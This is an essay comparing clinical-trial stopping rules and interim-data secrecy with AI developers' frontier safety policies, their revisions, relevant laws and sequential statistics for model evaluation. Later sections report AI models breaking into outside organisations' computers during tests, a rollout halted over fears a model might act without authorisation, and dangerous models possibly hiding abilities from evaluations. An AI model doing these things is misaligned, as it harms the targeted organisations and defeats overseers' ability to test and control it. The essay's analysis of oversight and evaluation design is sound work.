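The safeguards failed almost immediately. Orexigen's chief executive knew the results, according to PharmaLive's *Orexigen CEO Pledged To Keep Data Secret, But Not From Himself*. In July 2014 the company included the interim figures in a patent application for using the drug to reduce cardiovascular risk. The FDA approved the drug that September, but said far more people had learned the results than the application for approval required. It would no longer accept LIGHT as proof that the drug met the 1.4 limit and asked for a new trial, though it encouraged Orexigen to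 finish LIGHT.

The patent became public on 3 March 2015, and Orexigen reported the figures to the US financial regulator. Its shares rose 32%, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). Steven Nissen, who led the trial, said the release was "strictly forbidden".

The trial's statisticians happened to finish the halfway analysis the same day and found that most of the benefit had disappeared. The table shows how the results changed.

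| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| 51% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| 64% (last patient contact) | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

After the first analysis, there were 84 further events on the drug and 65 on placebo. A gap that size could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the drug protects the heart.

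The early lead had never been strong evidence. It was about 2.5 standard errors, while an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required about 4.3 with a quarter of the data collected. The first results also contained a clue that the lead was due to luck. Five people had died of heart disease in the drug group and 19 in the placebo group, but the difference came almost entirely from people who had already stopped taking their tablets. Among people still taking them, there were 23 events of all kinds on the drug and 30 on placebo.

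On 12 May 2015 the steering committee recommended ending the trial, and the companies agreed. The committee also published the halfway results so that doctors would not prescribe the drug to protect the heart. Nissen told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop the trial but felt it had no choice (*Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*). The trial never established whether the drug met the 1.4 limit. A replacement trial, CONVENE, was under way by March 2016, and its results were expected to take at least three years (Cleveland Clinic, 2016).

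LIGHT is excellent evidence that early results mislead people, but weaker evidence that leaks change how participants behave. Recruitment had ended two years before the patent appeared, and the trial closed too soon to show whether participants would drop out. Most had already stopped taking their tablets. After two years, only 27% of the drug group and 17% of the placebo group were still taking them. The committee may have been right that the trial could not be saved, but nobody tested this.

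Once Orexigen's managers knew the interim results, they may have felt obliged to shareholders to patent a valuable discovery, as PharmaLive points out. Having publicised the good results, the company also had to be careful about withholding worse ones. Investors sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court let them pursue the claim that Orexigen had misled them by not mentioning the newer data, as the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi (2019) reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Cert in Orexigen Suit*. A company that hasn't seen the interim results has none to patent or disclose, so confidentiality protects the sponsor as well as the trial.

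The FDA also bears some responsibility, because its two-stage plan relied on a company keeping valuable interim results from its own managers. In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and lessons from the abandoned LIGHT study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty warned that further breaches might force the agency to require full safety trials before approval. That would remove the temptation to share interim results, but patients would wait years longer for useful drugs.

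### When a decision gives the results away

FDA approval would have revealed something about LIGHT's interim results even if everyone had kept quiet. Meeting the 2.0 limit with 87 events required an estimated hazard ratio of 1.31 or lower, so anyone who knew the design could infer from the approval that the estimate was in that range.

Changes in sample size can reveal much more. Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients, and its rules say the board will recalculate the size halfway through to give 90% power for the effect seen so far. The required size is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the effect. If the sponsor then announces a new target of 1,500, a doctor who knows the rule can calculate that the estimated effect is √(1,000/1,500), or 82%, of what the planners expected.

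Planners can limit this in several ways:

- **Use combined data.** If fewer people are having heart attacks than expected, the sponsor can enlarge the trial without knowing how the groups compare. FDA considers such changes safe for the trial's integrity if they are planned in advance or made by people who have not seen the comparison.
- **Allow only a few sizes.** The rule might raise the target to 1,500 if the estimated effect is between 50% and 90% of the planned one, and otherwise leave it at 1,000. An increase then gives only a broad range. No increase could mean that the treatment is doing very well or very badly.
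- **Keep the formula confidential.** The public protocol can say that the size may change, while a document that investigators don't see contains the exact rule. The sponsor can also tell each hospital to keep recruiting without announcing a new total.

A single number can reveal just as much. A Canadian agency was funding a trial that added warfarin to aspirin in people with poor circulation in their legs. To help it decide whether to keep funding the trial, the agency asked the board for the conditional power, assuming the current trend continued. The agency didn't ask for the results themselves, but conditional power under the current trend depends only on the z-score and the share of data collected. If the board had answered "10%" at the halfway point, the agency could have calculated that the z-score was about 0.75, which in a trial with 90% power means a benefit about a third of the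 planned size.

The board refused. The trial's leaders asked experienced trial researchers whether a sponsor should receive such figures, and all of the more than two dozen who replied said no. A funder has a legitimate interest in not paying for a hopeless trial, but it can protect that interest by agreeing on a futility rule beforehand and letting the board apply it.

Even a recommendation to continue reveals a little about the interim results, because it suggests that they have not crossed a boundary. For example, a trial with 90% power might stop halfway for benefit at a z-score of 2.96 and for futility below zero. If it continues, the estimated benefit is probably between zero and 1.3 times the planned effect, so the sponsor learns very little. With a futility threshold of 0.97, the lower end rises to 42% of the planned effect, and a recommendation to continue becomes fairly good news.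 The recommendation is less informative if the futility rule is non-binding, because the board may have overridden it.

A board that recommends a major change has to show the sponsor some of the interim results. FDA suggests that sponsors set up internal procedures to limit who sees these results until the sponsor has decided whether to accept the recommendation. If the sponsor rejects it and continues the trial, a few senior people will still know why the board was worried. The sponsor has no good way to undo this, so those people should at least stay out of later decisions about the trial's design.

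### Should the board itself be masked?

Some boards review each group's results only under coded labels. Members may strongly hope a drug works or fear missing a harm, and masking makes them judge the results before they know which treatment is doing better.

Masking the board causes a problem because boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Suppose group A had been ahead by a z-score of 3.0 at the first look in the MERIT-HF heart failure trial. Under that trial's boundaries, the board should have continued if A was the drug and considered stopping if A was the placebo, but a masked board would not have known which A was. The arrhythmia trial's board probably lost time this way.

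Defenders of masking can reply that the board may unmask the treatment groups whenever it needs to. It could agree, for example, to do so if the groups differ by two standard errors. If the drug had no effect, the chance of that at any one look would be only about 5%, so the members would usually stay masked. This rule would work for a single endpoint such as death, but less well for a side effect that is worrying only if it occurs on the drug, or for a moderate harm that might be acceptable alongside a clear benefit.

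Side effects often reveal the groups anyway. In the LIGHT trial, 14.2% of people on the drug and 1.9% of those on placebo stopped treatment because of stomach and bowel problems. Statisticians could shuffle the labels from one table to the next, but then board members could not weigh benefits against side effects.

The case for an unmasked board is stronger, because the board's main job is to protect participants, and to do that it needs to know which treatment group is being harmed. Written stopping boundaries already limit how much members' hopes can influence their decisions. A board that prefers to start with coded groups should be able to find out immediately which treatment each group received, without asking or telling the sponsor.

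### Are participants owed the results?

Trial participants, who take the risks, are among those who don't see the interim results. In 2001 Richard Lilford and colleagues argued in the *British Medical Journal* that interim data should be public. They said that keeping people ignorant treats them merely as a means to an end, which Kant's moral philosophy forbids.

Fleming and colleagues reply that unreliable interim results are not knowledge, so withholding them does not keep anyone ignorant. They add that many people join trials partly to help future patients, so ruining a trial lets down these participants as well as the patients they hoped to help.

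The first part of this reply goes too far. Suppose a treatment has a z-score of 1.5 halfway through a trial. That is well short of a typical stopping boundary, but someone who began with no opinion would now give the treatment a 93% chance of being better than the control. A sceptic whose prior carried as much weight as a quarter of the planned data would still give it 89%. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the treatment may have side effects that have not appeared yet, but a seriously ill patient in the control group could still reasonably want to know the interim result.

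Consent is a better answer, because participants can agree at the start that nobody will tell them the interim results, and that an independent board will watch those results on their behalf and recommend stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Since they have accepted this arrangement, they are not being used. It also benefits them, because a trial that published every trend might never reach a conclusion.

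Critics could object that few patients understand what they give up by not seeing interim results. Participants can leave a trial at any time, but that right is worth less if they don't know how the trial is going. They might judge the arrangement more easily if the consent form stated plainly that the board may think one treatment is probably better and still let the trial continue. Some people would then refuse to join, but those who joined would know what they had agreed to.

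Making an exception for individuals who ask isn't practical, because in a trial with thousands of participants, telling anyone who wants to know would soon amount to telling everyone.

Unlike interim results, news from other trials is something participants could find for themselves. In 1998 a European trial reported that the drug betaseron slowed the worsening of multiple sclerosis. A similar North American trial was halfway through, and its board could see no benefit, with 18.9% of patients worsening on the drug and 18.5% on placebo. The board released none of these figures, but wrote to the investigators that their trial could still add important evidence. The trial finished on time in 2000, with 36.0% of patients worse on the drug and 34.4% on placebo.

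Another board chose to reveal a little about the interim results of a trial of oral ganciclovir, a drug meant to prevent a viral disease in people with HIV. In 1994, while the trial was under way, a different trial reported a large benefit. Letters to patients and their doctors described the other trial's findings and said that the interim results of the trial under way did not confirm them. The board's trial also ran to completion, and it found no clear benefit.

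Fleming and colleagues conclude from the multiple sclerosis trial that the ganciclovir board probably didn't need to release anything. That may be true, but both trials survived, so we can't tell from these two cases which approach is better. The ganciclovir letters suggest that a short, careful statement doesn't have to ruin a trial. They also gave participants useful information, since patients who had read only about the other trial might have left to take a drug that probably wasn't helping.

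## Advance commitments by AI developers and what became of them

Since 2023, AI developers have written their own stopping rules in documents called frontier safety policies. A company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it would need before going further. A trial sponsor agrees on its stopping rule with an independent board, but an AI company usually writes its policy alone, decides alone whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can rewrite the policy later.

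### If-then commitments

Most of these policies rely on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop work. Suppose tests show that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company would then need filters that block requests for such help. It would also need enough security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief could run the model without the filters. The company would hold back the release until both were ready. Under a stricter commitment, it would also stop training more powerful models until then.

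People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a commitment, since it requires little of a company until a model gets close to the threshold. The company also decides what to do before it has a finished product to sell.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such a policy, and four more joined them later. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared what the policies contained.

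| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

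All twelve companies planned for changes to their policies, but only six set conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere set no conditions for halting either. These counts include vague conditions as well as precise ones, so they probably overstate how much the companies had committed to.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

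Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work falls behind. Anthropic later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

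Anthropic's commitment to pause had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research institute GovAI, trace it through the footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

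The October 2024 version also gave Anthropic more freedom in judging its own models. The company had originally specified its tests in advance, but now relied on an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve them beforehand. A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but prompted more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards.

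According to its version history, Anthropic admitted several lapses under the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they might have underestimated the model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for reporting them. But it responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

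The policy's main test came in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution. The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. When it announced a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had developed these classifiers to comply with ASL-3. This is good evidence that an advance commitment can change what a company builds.

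Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The original standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. This may well be right, but because Anthropic relaxed the requirement days before it had to meet it, outsiders have reason to wonder whether it would have met the original one.

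### Version 3

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Protection against theft by governments, which it had planned to require for later models, is now a recommendation for the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

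Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that no company could yet defend its models against the most capable state attackers without help from national security agencies.

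Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that one had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public might then get a misleading picture of the risk. He acknowledged that dropping the implied pause was the biggest change in version 3.

He identifies a real problem, but clinical trials have it too. A drug company also has a reason to deny that its product has crossed a boundary for harm. Trial sponsors keep the boundary anyway and have an independent board compare the results with it.

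Anthropic promised more information in place of the pause. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its filters, almost three months early.

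Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both limited to models that could largely automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

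- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

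Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. The first may not apply often anyway. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it might also pause in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

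### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because a company that gives up revenue over a danger probably believes the danger is real. A report that describes the same danger and then justifies the release would attract much less attention.

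They became more favourable to the change after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception to continue, which would have tempted the company to play down how much risk its own models added. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They still wanted more unilateral promises, such as a minimum level of spending on the roadmap's goals, and noted that Anthropic largely assesses its own work.

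The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its commitments, but says it broke promises people had relied on. In his view, this makes it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic and for AI companies and governments to coordinate.

The exception gives Anthropic a partial defence, since it had never promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. But the exception applied when another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic writes in the new policy that a situation in which it paused while less careful rivals pressed ahead "has not yet arisen". It removed the commitment because it expected competition to make it too hard to keep, which is when a commitment matters most. The critics are therefore right that the promise was less reliable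 than Anthropic had led people to believe. Williams and Freund are also right that it was better to find this out in February 2026 than during an emergency.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has also repeatedly changed its threshold for AI that can do AI research. Such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner, because better models would help build their successors.

Until February 2026, a model crossed the first such threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced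 the threshold with a much higher one, based on AI compressing two years of progress into one.

Anthropic clarified the new definition in April and revised it in July. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, so that two years' progress happens in one, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, each would improve ninefold in a year, and the combined gain would be 81-fold.

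The earlier wording left open whether the threshold would be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. In July, Anthropic revised the wording to exclude this case, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The reasoning is coherent, but the following month Anthropic published a report that judged its own models against the revised threshold and concluded that they had not reached it. If a trial sponsor changed a stopping boundary in this way after seeing the interim results, the change would cast doubt on the trial's conclusion.

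METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had probably been passed already.

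METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The estimate alone cannot establish whether they had, because its range extends well below two.

Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid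 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The Risk Reports have nevertheless revealed problems. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had formally kept its ASL-3 commitment while part of the protection was missing. Under earlier versions of the policy, outsiders might never have learned of this.

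### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards even during development.

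Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, automated AI research, and models that might resist human control.

| | Who sets the thresholds | Who decides whether a model has crossed one, and what to do | Who can change the policy |
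|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The company, with an internal safety group approving the descriptions of each danger | The company's leadership, advised by the same group; the board can reverse decisions | The company's leadership, advised by the same group |
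| Google DeepMind | The company | Internal governance bodies | The company |

All three developers can change their policies at any time, including after testing a model. Anthropic requires approval from both the board and the trust if its case for continuing depends heavily on the risks competitors already create. This is a useful check, but the board has a duty to the company as well as to the public.

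OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their commitments depend on what competitors do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind says more generally that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

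OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, and the public announcement would at least let outsiders know that OpenAI had used the clause. But such clauses could let companies lower their standards one after another while each follows its own policy. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second can relax its standards in response, which gives a third a reason to do the same.

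### What the law can enforce

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to pause. A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

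A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal obligations mainly through the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the framework weaker than the policy and said it has no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models. If Calvin is right, the state can enforce less than the public might expect from reading the Responsible Scaling Policy.

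New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped that ban and followed California's approach.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state law. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice offers them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must not go ahead with a model if they judge its risk unacceptable, but they decide for themselves what is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's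 duties also apply to developers that do not sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law gives.

### Models that companies delayed or restricted

The activation of ASL-3 is the clearest case in which a threshold led to restrictions on a model. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological risk and added safeguards before releasing it. Both companies had their safeguards ready by launch, so neither case shows whether the company would have held back a finished product for months.

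Longer delays have mostly come from companies' case-by-case decisions. Amodei counts the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among the company's costly choices for safety. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software, although version 3 has no threshold for cyberattacks. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns for safety* (2026). The researchers reportedly worried that the model might act without authorisation, not that it had reached a particular capability threshold.

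On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a broader slowdown. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

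Anthropic's decision to slow down is some evidence that a company can do so by itself. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it. But share prices move for many reasons, and a six-week delay is much easier to accept than an open-ended pause. The slowdown also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of when it has done enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to Anthropic's original commitment, except that it would bind every developer and Anthropic could not drop it.

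## Whether stopping criteria for AI development can be fixed in advance

Somebody would have to write the thresholds for a law like the one Amodei wants before knowing which models they would stop. The argument for doing this the way clinical trials do has four premises:

1. The people who decide whether to continue have reasons to read unclear results favourably.
2. It is possible to write criteria exact enough to bind them.
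3. People with no stake in the outcome can apply those criteria.
4. Keeping the results from the people who build the model protects that judgement.

If all four are true, AI developers should fix their stopping criteria in advance and let outsiders apply them. Pre-commitment would be unnecessary if developers judged their own results impartially, and it would be impossible if nobody could write exact criteria. Both questions need answers before anyone decides who should apply the criteria.

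### Reasons to read results favourably

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU lists intrusions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mostly during tests. An incident like this could mean that the model was pursuing goals its developer never intended, or just that the testers had left open a connection they should have closed.

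Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked this back, according to Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it attacked someone once it got there. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its model had broken into three companies in May.

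These companies had a lot to lose. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November. They also sometimes act against their own interests, as when Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs for break-ins and published what it found. But the premise holds even if companies are honest, because it requires only that they gain from the more favorable interpretation when the evidence allows two, and they clearly do.

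### Testing until the model passes

Suppose a developer has a test that catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, so a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing. Suppose also that the developer can run the test up to five times, perhaps with new questions or different testers, and accepts the first pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that a dangerous model fails all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least once.

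Stopping at every alarm creates the opposite problem. If a test wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of safe models, a company that ran it at five checkpoints during training would halt 23% of its safe training runs (1 − 0.95⁵). Its staff would soon look for reasons to ignore alarms.

The table compares some rules the developer could adopt beforehand.

| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model stopped |
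|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 5% |
| Up to five tests, first pass counts | 67% | Almost never |
| Five tests, any alarm stops the model | 0.03% | 23% |
| Five tests, two alarms stop the model | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| One test; after an alarm, the model must pass two more | 23% | 0.5% |

A fixed schedule of five tests with a two-alarm limit makes both errors less often than a single test, because it uses five times as much data and the developer can't discard any of it. The rule in the last row requires less testing. It lets the developer check whether an alarm was a mistake, which cuts false alarms tenfold, and a dangerous model's chance of passing is only slightly higher than with a single test. If passing one retest were enough, that chance would rise to 36%.

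Real tests are rarely independent. If a fifth of dangerous models can hide their abilities from every version of the test, five tests will miss those models just as one test would. A developer could also adjust the model between attempts until it passes, which might push the pass rate above 67% without making the model safer. A retesting rule therefore has to specify both how many attempts are allowed and what counts as a new model.

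### Who has to prove what

In a drug trial, the sponsor has to prove that the drug works. AI developers can choose between a safe default, which lets a model go ahead unless tests show that it is dangerous, and an unsafe default, which holds it back until tests show that it is safe.

Suppose 50 teams try to get dangerous help from a model and all fail. If the company presumes the model is safe, it has no evidence against that and releases the model. If it presumes the model is unsafe, the 50 failures show only that the success rate is below 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

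*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a doctor who has worked on clinical trials, notes that vaccine developers need about the same number of participants to detect side effects that rare. But a realistic attempt by a well-funded group might cost $1 million, so 3,000 attempts would cost $3 billion. Amateur attempts are much cheaper. Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick an AI system, has had more than a million sessions.

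Even 3,000 attempts can miss something important. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations in its 141,000 test runs. If each happened in a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a sample of 3,000 runs would have a 6% chance of including one.

Assuming that every model is unsafe for every danger until tests show otherwise would be impractical, while assuming safety by default rewards companies for testing less thoroughly. A staged standard seems better, like the one the FDA set for heart risk in the LIGHT trial. An AI developer could rule out a success rate of 1 in 100 before a limited release, which takes about 300 attempts with no successes, and 1 in 1,000 before a general release. Anthropic used a version of the unsafe default in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

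### Sequential statistics for AI tests

AI researchers have started to borrow the methods that clinical trials use to analyse data repeatedly as it accumulates. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies group sequential designs to model evaluation and finds that the savings in time and data often outweigh the extra computing.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand price charts, explains why ordinary statistics are a poor fit for such evaluations. Evaluators pay for each query and often stop because the money has run out, the company has withdrawn the model or the results already look clear. Stopping for these reasons invalidates a test that assumes a fixed sample size. The paper instead uses e-values, the method in which a gambler bets against a hypothesis and may stop at any time.

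Suppose a safe model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts and a dangerous model does so in 5%. The e-value starts at 1. Each dangerous answer multiplies it by 5, because a dangerous model is five times as likely to give one, and each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The developer stops if the e-value reaches 20, which happens to at most 5% of safe models however long the testing lasts. Two dangerous answers in the first seven attempts, or three in the first 47, would be enough.

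If the default is to treat the model as unsafe, the developer reverses the bet. The e-value now measures evidence against the assumption that the model is dangerous. It rises by about 4% with each harmless answer and falls to a fifth with each dangerous one. The model passes after 73 harmless answers in a row, and each dangerous answer adds about 39 to the number of harmless answers it needs.

This largely solves the retesting problem. The developer can test for as long as it likes, and a dangerous model still has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, compared with 67% under the careless rule. This limit holds only if every attempt counts. If the developer abandons bad runs and starts again from 1, five fresh starts could raise the chance to 23%. A hundred rewordings of one request also provide much less evidence than a hundred different requests, so *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* bets on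 the average score of each group of related questions.

Trial statisticians already know this mathematics. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that tests based on a sequence of e-values are formally equivalent to methods for changing a trial's design while it runs. With two simple hypotheses, as in the example, the e-value test is Abraham Wald's test from the 1940s without its lower limit for accepting the starting hypothesis.

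AI auditors sometimes need more freedom than a trial allows, because a good tester follows up weak answers and so can't list every question in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends e-values to this kind of search, which controls the false positive rate even if the auditor chooses each test after seeing the last result. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how quickly different betting methods reach a decision on simulated data.

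Bayesian methods still require care with stopping rules. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the past decade's work in statistics, reports that Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, are unaffected by stopping rules only under certain conditions.

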